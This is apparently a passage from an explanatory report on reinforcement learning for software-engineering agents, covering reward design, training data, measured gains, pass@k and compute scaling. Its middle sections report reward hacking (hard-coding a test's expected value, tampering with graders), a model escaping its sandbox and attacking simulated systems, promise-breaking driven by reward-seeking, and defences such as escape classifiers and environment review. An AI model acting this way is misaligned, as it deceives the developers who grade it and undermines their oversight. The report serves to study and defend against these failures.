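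Planting bugs saves most of the setup work because each repository can supply many tasks. SWE-smith gets about 390 tasks from each repository, while the main set of SWE-rebench V2 gets nine. The original code also supplies a known correct answer. But planted bugs lack the user confusion and partly relevant error logs found in real reports, which is part of the reason Badertdinov and colleagues avoided synthetic bugs. An agent trained on SWE-smith's 128 projects may also learn a lot that is specific to those projects.

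The extra set of tasks in SWE-rebench V2 uses real code changes, but most pull requests have no linked issue, so a model writes the task description after seeing the solution. In a sample of 509 such descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the implementation and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

Bug fixes are also fairly small tasks. The median task in SWE-rebench V2 changes 34 lines in three files. Researchers have since moved on to larger tasks. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) cites collections in which the agent reproduces a whole program or generates an entire repository from scratch.

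### Tests, resemblance and judges

Running tests gives the most direct evidence that a patch works, but the result is only pass or fail. A nearly finished patch scores the same as an empty one, and readability doesn't affect the score. Training on test results is also limited to projects that someone has managed to install.

SWE-RL rewards a patch for how closely it resembles the human one. This reward requires only the text of the accepted change, so it avoids the installation problem and can draw on millions of pull requests instead of tens of thousands. But it penalises good repairs that look different.

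A language model can also act as the judge. It can assess patches to projects that won't install, and consider readability or whether the agent followed instructions. But even infrequent mistakes can distort training. Suppose that 10% of an agent's patches are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Each accepted group then makes up 9% of all patches, so half of the patches that training reinforces are wrong. Random errors mostly average out over many rollouts, but if the judge consistently overrates something, such as a confident summary, the agent learns to produce it. *SWE-TRACE* cites a 2025 argument that picking the best of several finished patches isn't enough to show that a judge works as a training signal, because its scores must also be well calibrated.

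Many developers combine these signals. Cognition subtracts a penalty for the resources a rollout uses, and SWE-MILE adds credit for partial progress. Badertdinov and colleagues want to add speed and memory use, which a program can measure as easily as it can run a test.

### How a test can teach cheating

In the DeepChem task, the user's script and the hidden test both make a dataset of ten rows and remove one, so an agent could pass by making `get_shape` return nine for any dataset that started with ten rows. This patch is useless to DeepChem's users, but it earns a reward of 1, and the policy gradient makes every step that led to it more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking. An agent can also tamper with the program that runs the tests or search the sandbox for the grading script.

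Broken tasks make the problem worse. If a test requires a function name that nobody could guess, every honest attempt fails. When all eight attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from the task. But if one passes by cheating, GRPO strongly reinforces the cheating, because that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight with rewards of 0 and 1.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in the company's own training, environments that are easy to cheat in or impossible to solve honestly contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive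 disclaimers.

By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. People had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms.

To find out what such environments do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In later simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' simulated systems to get a better score. Neither the same model before this training nor the public models Anthropic tested did anything as severe. Because all 80 environments were defective, the experiment is weaker evidence about an ordinary training run, in which perhaps one environment in ten has a fault.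 Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* points out that the model behaved no worse than a regular one on tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading.

The same essay paraphrases OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's distinction between automated graders, which a model can hack outright, and graders that apply loose written criteria, which a model can only flatter or game. Both behaviors have occurred at Anthropic.

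### Learning to please the grader

A model may hard-code an answer because that worked before, without considering the grader. Or it may work out what the grader will reward and produce that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour, because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend act identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

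*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's claimed the reverse. The team taught the claims through training because a model that reads such a claim in its instructions may suspect a test. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

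The team did this with two snapshots from the training of OpenAI's o3. The later snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

The later snapshot broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so these figures don't mean that the documents made it dishonest. It stopped breaking the promise because it believed the grader wanted honesty, so its good behaviour depended on what it thought would earn a reward.

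A second set of tests used harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the snapshots on average followed the grader's supposed preference more often as training went on. When the documents instead gave users and developers conflicting preferences, the snapshots' choices between them changed little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to any stated wish. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had already learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

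The o3 snapshots had no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI sold. The training run was also for capabilities in general, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from software tasks. In its post on the work, OpenAI adds that the definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that wants approval to avoid modification.

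### Why unrewarded habits spread

Nobody at Anthropic rewarded notes to a reviewer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how such a habit can spread anyway, using an equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s$ measure how much of a trait an output has, and let $\omega$ be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of the trait after the update is $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, computed over the old outputs. Since $\omega$ averages 1, the change in the trait is

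$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

A trait therefore spreads if it tends to occur in outputs that the update makes more likely, whether or not it helped them succeed. In the simplest case, $\omega$ rises in proportion to the reward. If a fraction $p$ of attempts have the trait, and they succeed at a rate $r_1$ while the others succeed at a rate $r_0$, then

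$$\Delta T = k\,p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $k$ is the strength of the update. Suppose that 20% of attempts contain notes to a reviewer, that half of these pass and that 30% of the others do. With $k = 0.1$, the notes become 0.32 percentage points more common in one update, even if careful attempts merely happen to include them. A habit found in only 1% of attempts would gain just 0.02 points.

Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When at least half the hints were right, the model followed almost every hint after 100 updates, even on a separate set of questions where all the hints were wrong.

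*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to 318 real training runs. A behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped predict its frequency afterwards, but that frequency could change dramatically. Forecasts were better when they combined the initial frequency with the advantage the behaviour had under the reward. Predicted and actual gains in reward had a correlation of 0.79. A developer may thus be able to spot a behaviour that is about to spread before paying for the whole run.

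Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. It separately measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. A trick for fooling one project's tests helps only on that project's tasks, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help on every project. *Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking prevails if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very rare.

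When a model learns a narrow trick, developers usually add more kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues expect this to fail against a model that is good at seeking reward, because it would score well on the new tasks too.

### What developers do about it

The first defence is to repair the environments. After its freeze, Anthropic required every environment to follow a common specification, and every repaired one to pass a new review before returning to training. Hidden tests also help. So do tests that check whether previously working behaviour still works, which the DeepChem task lacked.

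Developers also monitor the rollouts. During the summer of 2026, Anthropic added a classifier for escape attempts to its riskier training environments. It had to design the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. The company also tries not to train on the model's chain of thought, because punishing a model for writing down its plan to cheat may only teach it to leave the plan out. In the spring, it found that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in some runs.

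In another method, inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it is no longer disobedient. The model may still cheat, but it is less likely to generalise from cheating on tests to deceiving people. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists this as one of three measures that worked in a 2025 Anthropic study, along with preventing the hacks and adding varied safety training. Højmark and colleagues call inoculation prompting a partial fix that can still generalise badly.

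A newer approach penalises signs of cheating inside the network. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment by the startup Goodfire in which models solved maths puzzles with access to an answer file they were told not to open. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. Goodfire then based part of the reward on the output of a small detector of internal activity linked to cheating, which the company says sharply reduced the behaviour. The models were about one three-hundredth the size of the leading ones, and nobody has shown that a large model wouldn't learn to evade the detector.

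### Which models had this training

Public evidence about training is thinnest for 2024, the year the acceleration is supposed to have begun. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June and an upgraded version in October, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 49%. When Anthropic announced the upgrade, it gave the scores but didn't explain the training. Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025) credits reinforcement learning with making Claude 3.5 Sonnet possible, and describes an industry-wide change in training methods at about that time. This account is a journalist's reasonable inference rather than a disclosure by Anthropic.

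OpenAI's o1 came out in the same autumn. Epoch AI says it was trained on maths and coding problems with verifiable answers, which needn't involve an agent working in a repository.

Firmer evidence begins in 2025. DeepSeek wrote in its January report on the reasoning model R1 that it had not used reinforcement learning extensively on software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and that R1 was therefore not much better at such work than the model it was built from. Anthropic has since said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, tended to hack rewards, which the company noticed only late in training. In May, OpenAI said that it had trained codex-1, a version of o3 for its Codex coding agent, with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks in a variety of environments. Chinese developers published more numbers. *GLM-5* (2026), for example, describes environments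 built from real issues in thousands of repositories.

| Date | Model | Training on software tasks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June and October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Probably some reinforcement learning for agents; scale unknown | Inferred |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Little, because checking was slow | Disclosed |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reinforcement learning in which the model hacked rewards; scale unknown | Disclosed |
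| May 2025 | codex-1 | Real coding tasks in varied environments; scale unknown | Disclosed |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | Software tasks in sandboxes | Disclosed |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | GitHub issues with unit tests; over 10,000 sandboxes at once | Disclosed |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-Coder | Long coding tasks; 20,000 environments in parallel | Disclosed |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | More than 24,000 tasks for coding agents | Disclosed |
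| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Over 10,000 environments in nine languages | Disclosed |
| February 2026 | MiniMax-M2.5 | Hundreds of thousands of environments, not all for software | Disclosed |

The figures measure different things. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, reported how many sandboxes they could run at once, and a thousand sandboxes might all be running attempts at the same few tasks. DeepSeek counted distinct tasks. None of these figures shows how much compute was used for training, because a developer can train on the same 10,000 tasks once or fifty times.

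Spending is the best available clue to what the leading American companies train on. Epoch AI cites a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. That sum would cover far more than GitHub issues, since Badertdinov and colleagues used only about $1,900 worth of model calls to try to set up 21,692 repositories, and got about a fifth of them working.

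In less than a year, DeepSeek went from a model with little of this training to one trained on tens of thousands of tasks. If other companies moved at a similar pace, large-scale agentic training on software took place mostly in 2025 and later. It could then explain fast progress in those years more easily than a break in the trend in early or mid-2024, unless Anthropic or OpenAI had started well before they said anything about it.

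## How much does the training add to a fixed base model?

Several teams have tested a model, trained it with reinforcement learning on software tasks, and tested it again. Both versions share the same pretraining, so pretraining compute and data can't explain the difference between their scores. Most teams start with a model that already follows instructions, and some with one that already reasons at length. Few start with a base model in the strict sense, so the experiments measure what the new training adds to earlier training of other kinds.

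### Scores before and after

Together AI's agent DeepSWE is the simplest case, because the team used no demonstrations. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model by Alibaba that already had a thinking mode, and trained it for 200 steps on 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym. They had removed tasks from any project that also appears in SWE-bench Verified. With R2E-Gym's scaffold and a limit of 100 agent steps, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%, averaged over 16 runs. Training took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 chips. With 512 rollouts per training step, the model made about 100,000 attempts, or about 23 per task.

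Golubev and colleagues began with an older and larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, in a scaffold modelled on the open-source SWE-agent. Fine-tuning on the model's own successes raised its score from 11.4% to 20.5%, and more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 39.0%. They also tested the model on two monthly sets of issues kept out of training. Its scores on these rose from 14.5% to 35.0% and from 14.6% to 31.7% over both stages, so the gain isn't specific to one well-known benchmark.

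Most of the improvement came in the first stage of reinforcement learning, which used the shorter context window. The second stage added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified but no clear gain on the monthly sets. The team tested the first-stage model with the shorter window, so some of those 3.3 points may come from the longer window at test time.

Other runs achieved less. SkyRL-Agent, a 14-billion-parameter model in Golubev and colleagues' comparison of published agents, went from 18.0% to only 21.6%.

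The strongest starting model in these experiments is Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained it for 108 steps on 1,700 expert-written tasks. They left the original network unchanged and trained only a small set of added parameters. The reward was the fraction of hidden checks that the agent's work passed, or zero if the agent broke something that had worked before. The researchers work for Surge AI, which built the tasks and so has an interest in the result.

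The model improved on all six benchmarks it was tested on. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder GitHub issues, it went from 60.1% to 64.8% with mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold much like the one used in training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 difficult command-line tasks, it went from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects could take an expert up to 400 hours, it went from solving one of 20 to solving five. The Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon tests used scaffolds that the model had not trained with, so the gains did not come only from learning to use the training scaffold.

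Each result comes from a single run, and two of the starting scores come from public leaderboards, which can affect the measured improvement. On another benchmark, also named DeepSWE, the untrained model scored 31.0% on the leaderboard but 26.5% in Mehta and colleagues' own run. The trained model scored 43.4%, well above both. Across the independent task sets combined, improvements this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

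*SWE-Universe* (2026) reports a gain of similar size for a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which rose from about 32% to 42.0% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The 42.0% is the highest point on the training curve, so it probably overstates the model's performance slightly.

### What a low starting score means

A model's score before training depends partly on the scaffold. Golubev and colleagues measured 11.4% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but their table of other teams' results lists the same model at 25.4%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22.8% in the Golubev team's setup with default settings, and 62.4% in OpenAI's setup with high reasoning effort.

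A model capable of fixing a bug can also fail because its commands are malformed, which was the main weakness of Golubev and colleagues' original model. Part of the improvement in such experiments therefore comes from the model learning to use its tools. Users benefit from that, but it is easy to achieve, and a leading model that has already been through several rounds of agent training has little left to gain from it.

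### Separating reinforcement learning from everything else

Headline figures often combine several methods. Together AI announced DeepSWE with a score of 59%, which includes the gain from choosing the best of 16 attempts. The table shows how many percentage points each method added on SWE-bench Verified in three of the experiments.

| Experiment | Imitating own successes | Imitating stronger models | Reinforcement learning | Picking from several attempts |
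|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI, Qwen3-32B | – | – | 19.2 | 16.8 (from 16) |
| Golubev and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B | 9.1 | – | 18.5 | – |
| *SWE-Master*, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | – | 51.6 | 3.6 | 9.4 (from 8) |

*SWE-Master* got nearly all of its improvement from imitation. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on about 12,600 successful attempts by two stronger open models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. This raised the score from 6.2% to 57.8%, although the 6.2% was measured with a different scaffold. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 61.4%. A 4-billion-parameter model trained the same way gained slightly more from reinforcement learning, going from 27.6% to 33.4%.

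Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning partly teach the same things, and whichever comes first produces the gain from what they share. The gains of 19 points in one laboratory and four in another therefore don't measure what reinforcement learning is worth by itself. Golubev and colleagues' model would probably have learned to format its commands during reinforcement learning if fine-tuning hadn't already taught it. Together AI also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on attempts by Claude models before reinforcement learning, and those versions did not improve in 100 steps of it. Yet DeepSWE, trained without a teacher, scored about the same as SWE-agent-LM-32B, which reached 40.2% purely by imitating a stronger model.

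Imitation also passes on the results of earlier reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reinforcement learning, and a student model trained to imitate it gets some of the benefit without any rollouts of its own. This gain counts as fine-tuning for the student, but for the industry as a whole, some of it comes from the earlier reinforcement learning.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, compared the stages of training. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a true base model, and continued its pretraining on about 150 billion tokens, largely GitHub issues and code changes. They then fine-tuned it on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and, finally, applied reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model received the relevant files and wrote a patch or a test in one pass, rather than working as an agent, and the reward depended on the results of running the tests.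 The finished model solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one patch and one test per issue, and 60.4% when it wrote 40 of each and used the tests to choose a patch.

To see which stage had prepared the model best for work as an agent, the researchers fine-tuned the version from each stage on recorded sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The version with reinforcement learning needed about 8 million tokens of this data to match the best score that the original base model reached with 400 million. The version with only the extra pretraining did about as well after fine-tuning on 200 sessions, so most of the reduction came from the additional pretraining data. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped more with persistence. After fine-tuning on all 5,016 sessions, the version with reinforcement learning scored 48.6% as an agent and kept solving further tasks beyond 70 turns, while the one built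 on the original base model levelled off at around 50 turns.

Picking the best of several attempts uses inference compute and doesn't change the model that writes the patches. Together AI used a trained judge and model-written tests to choose among DeepSWE's patches, which gave a score of 59%. Perfect selection from the same 16 patches would have given 71%, so this method achieved a little over half of the possible gain. An earlier R2E-Gym agent, trained only by imitation, gained 15 points in much the same way, from 34.4% to 49.4%. DeepSWE's 59% should be compared with figures like that 49.4%, not with the 23% that Qwen3-32B scored in single attempts.

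### New ability or better odds?

A higher score can mean that a model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more often solves problems it sometimes solved already. Researchers try to tell these apart by giving both versions many attempts and comparing their pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If a base model solves a task in 5% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 32 independent attempts is $1-0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Training that raises the 5% to 50% makes a single attempt ten times as likely to succeed, but raises the chance over 32 attempts only from 81% to nearly 100%. The base model already had most of the ability, in the sense that a user who made 32 attempts and could reliably check them would usually have found a correct solution.

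The original model can even solve more tasks than the trained version if both get enough attempts. Suppose the original solves each task on 5% of attempts, while the trained version solves half the tasks on 40% of attempts and never solves the other half. With one attempt per task, the trained version solves 20% of tasks on average and the original solves 5%. The original overtakes it at 14 attempts, and by 32 it solves an average of 81% of tasks at least once, compared with 50% for the trained version.

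*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, single-pass programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In the team's own training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could.

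A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by luck, even if its reasoning is wrong. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The original model had solved 25 of these, with at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Programs that must pass a set of tests are even harder to get right by luck. The team also checked whether the trained models did worse because their answers varied too little. Raising the randomness of their output helped slightly, but the original models still did better. By contrast, a model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning outperformed its original at every number of attempts, which the team takes as evidence that a model can learn methods it lacked from another model.

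*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a later study of what changes inside the network, supports the same conclusion. It examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but it already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so they were not far beyond its ability. The study attributes most of the benefit of short training to formatting and similar scaffolding, and a modest real gain in reasoning to longer training.

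The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that they studied problems on which the original model was already fairly good, and training that was too short. ProRL, a 2025 project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer, reported new abilities where the starting model did poorly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that those gains were on puzzles about letters arranged in two dimensions. It also describes a cleaner test, a family of synthetic programming problems designed to require an unfamiliar strategy. After reinforcement learning in stages, the model solved the whole family. These results refute the strong claim that reinforcement learning can only re-weight what a model already does. They don't show that it usually does more than that, because the researchers chose problems that required new strategies.

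Pass@k also can't prove that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts will almost always fail all 256 tries at pass@256. If training raises that rate to 50%, researchers could reasonably call the result either a new ability or better odds on an existing one.

### Many attempts at multi-step tasks

Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might overcome the limit they had found, and results for agents do look different so far. In Golubev and colleagues' experiment, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 31.0% to 43.0% with fine-tuning, and then to 58.4% with reinforcement learning. The trained agent solved more tasks in one attempt (39.0%) than the original model did in ten.

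But ten attempts may be too few for the original to catch up. If success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1), a rough extrapolation from the scores for one and ten attempts suggests that the original would need several hundred attempts to reach 58.4%, and the fine-tuned version about 75 attempts. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning could therefore still be better odds on tasks that the fine-tuned agent solved occasionally.

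In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 64 attempts per question, though with a search tool instead of a codebase. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and another by imitation, on the same 200 questions. Some test questions required two searches, with the second depending on what the first had found. With 64 attempts, the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 81 of 100 of these questions, the original model 77 and the copy trained by imitation 73. On maths problems without the tool, the reinforcement learning copy and the original both solved 84.

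The lead over the original model is small: the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved five questions that the original missed, and missed one that the original solved. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The comparison with imitation is more convincing, because the reinforcement learning copy solved nine questions that the copy trained by imitation missed, and missed only one that the other solved. Yue and colleagues found the reverse for imitation, but their model learned from a large collection of a stronger model's reasoning, while the one here had only 200 expert examples, built from annotations in the dataset.

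*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models on four kinds of interactive task, including programming problems with up to ten turns. The trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. With eight attempts at the programming problems, reinforcement learning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 48.3% to 59.0%. When the researchers allowed only a quarter of the turns, the trained model scored 29.2%, below the original's 34.0%.

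These three experiments make it doubtful that a limit found on single-pass problems applies to agents. However, none of them gave an agent hundreds of attempts at real repositories, which repeating Yue and colleagues' test would require.

The base model's failures also suggest that it already had most of the knowledge it needed. Mehta and colleagues examined the 83 tasks that untrained Kimi K2.7 Code failed on the DeepSWE benchmark. In the median failure, its code passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. One task for the web library FastAPI had 20 requirements, including that two functions should be methods of a particular object. The untrained model built almost everything correctly but put the two functions elsewhere in the file, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137. The untrained model lacked the habit of checking every requirement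 before submitting. Changing such a habit takes very little training, which fits the fact that 1,700 tasks and a small set of added parameters were enough.

### How reliability can look like a leap

A long task can turn a small improvement in reliability into a large improvement in results. If a task has $n$ steps, every step must succeed, and each does so with probability $q$, the agent completes the task with probability $q^n$. The length it completes half the time is

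$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-q}.$$

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99%, that length rises to about 69 steps. The difference would be hard to notice from watching single steps, but on a 100-step task it raises the success rate from 13% to 37%. Halving the error rate again, to 0.5%, raises it to 61%.

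This also makes it harder to tell a new ability from better odds. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. A pass@k test with 256 attempts would almost certainly record the task as impossible for the agent, even though it can usually do each step. At 99% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Zhu and colleagues saw signs of this in their models. On command-line tasks, the trained model's individual actions were only slightly less probable under the original model than the original's own actions. But over a whole successful attempt, the trained model's exact text was vastly more probable under the trained model than under the original.

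The same formula lets us compare gains from different starting points. If the success rate falls with task length $n$ as $q^n$, and training raises the score on a set of tasks from $S_0$ to $S_1$, then the trained agent can handle tasks $\ln S_0/\ln S_1$ times as long with the same chance of success.

| Reinforcement learning in | Test | Before | After | Length at equal success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
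| Together AI | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% | 1.7 times |
| Golubev and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 20.5% | 39.0% | 1.7 times |
| *SWE-Master*, 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% | 1.1 times |
| *SWE-Master*, 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% | 1.2 times |
| Mehta and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 1.2 times |
| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 2.0 times |

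By this measure, Kimi K2.7 Code's 15-point gain on Terminal-Bench is a bigger improvement than DeepSWE's 19-point gain, because it halves the rate of fatal mistakes. These figures are only a rough guide, since real benchmarks mix short and long tasks, and some tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length.

The formula's biggest simplification is to assume that one mistake makes the whole attempt fail. The agent in the DeepChem example, however, could run the user's script, see that its edit had failed and try another. Zhu and colleagues tested whether training improves single steps or the response to mistakes. They put the original and trained models in identical situations, sampled 16 next actions from each and scored them. On the programming problems, the trained model's actions were better in only 46.8% of situations. When the researchers first inserted a wrong action, the trained model's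 actions were better in 67.3% of situations, and it went on to solve 38.5% of those problems, compared with 22.9% for the original.

Better error recovery can produce the same doubling without any improvement in single steps. Suppose that 4% of an agent's steps go wrong and that it repairs half of these errors. The other half, 2% of all steps, are fatal, so the agent has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps. If it learns to repair three quarters of its errors, only 1% of steps are fatal and the length rises to 69. The $q$ in the formula is then best understood as the chance that a step either goes right or leads to an error the agent later fixes. This also explains why the trained models needed more turns to show their advantage, since repairing mistakes takes extra turns.

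### From small models to leading ones

These experiments show that reinforcement learning on software tasks can make a given model much better at such tasks, including those from unfamiliar projects and in unfamiliar scaffolds. They are weaker evidence of how much this training has added to the leading models.

One reason is that most of the open experiments started from very weak agents. A model that solves 11% of SWE-bench Verified still has easy improvements to make, and reinforcement learning added much less in *SWE-Master*, where the model began at 57.8%. Results for Kimi K2.7 Code suggest that strong models can still gain a lot on harder benchmarks. Its predecessor Kimi K2 had already been trained with reinforcement learning on GitHub issues, so 1,700 well-made tasks probably added to training of the same kind. The method in *SWE-Universe* was also used to train Qwen3-Max-Thinking,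 a flagship model that scored 75.3% on SWE-bench Verified.

Results from small models can also understate how much reinforcement learning helps at the frontier. A small developer can cheaply copy a stronger model, and *SWE-Master* got most of its improvement that way. The developer of the strongest model has no better model to copy, so it has to find better behaviour through its own model's attempts or pay people to demonstrate it. Leading companies can also afford far more environments and rollouts than Together AI, which used 4,500 tasks over six days.

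Nearly all of these experiments used Qwen models, apart from the one on Kimi K2.7 Code. If Qwen's pretraining data contains a lot of material that resembles agents at work, reinforcement learning would have more latent ability than usual to bring out, and the gains might be smaller for another family of models.

A comparison before and after training also measures only a one-time gain, not a lasting increase in the rate of progress. For reinforcement learning to keep progress faster, each generation would have to gain more from it than the last, for instance because developers use more compute for it and the extra compute keeps improving results.

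## How do the gains grow with reinforcement learning compute?

OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier, according to Epoch AI's May 2025 analysis *How far can reasoning models scale*. At that pace, compute grows a thousandfold in a year. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount to a model's score, the score rises by three times that amount in a year. But once reinforcement learning takes up much of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which Epoch AI put at about fourfold a year. The score would then rise by 0.6 times that amount in a year, a fifth as much as before.

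Even steady returns to reinforcement learning compute can therefore produce only a temporary burst of progress. Progress will stay faster only if reinforcement learning keeps improving models when its compute grows more slowly, and improves them more than the same compute would in pretraining.

### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on measuring how success rates rise during training. They fitted the curve

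$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the success rate on held-out problems after training with compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. For their best recipe, $B$ was about 2. A run with that value has made 10% of its gain at a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, so the middle 80% of the gain takes a ninefold increase in compute. With $B = 1$, it would take an 81-fold increase.

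The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. But nearly all the training was on maths problems that the model answered in one pass. One experiment added programming problems, and results on both subjects followed the same kind of curve. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agents to future research.

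The formula describes a fixed model with fixed training data. Extra compute in these runs meant more passes over the same 53,000 or so maths problems, so it isn't surprising that the gains ran out. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, and allowing longer chains of thought also raised it. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many of the algorithmic details that teams argue about, such as whether to divide advantages by the standard deviation, mostly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling. A plateau in one run doesn't prove that the industry has reached one, because each new model and each new set of tasks starts a new curve.

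### Straight lines and plateaus

The middle of this curve is almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a straight line to model runs that are still far from their ceiling, so each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount to the reward. It also finds that a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, helps predict how it will respond to reinforcement learning.

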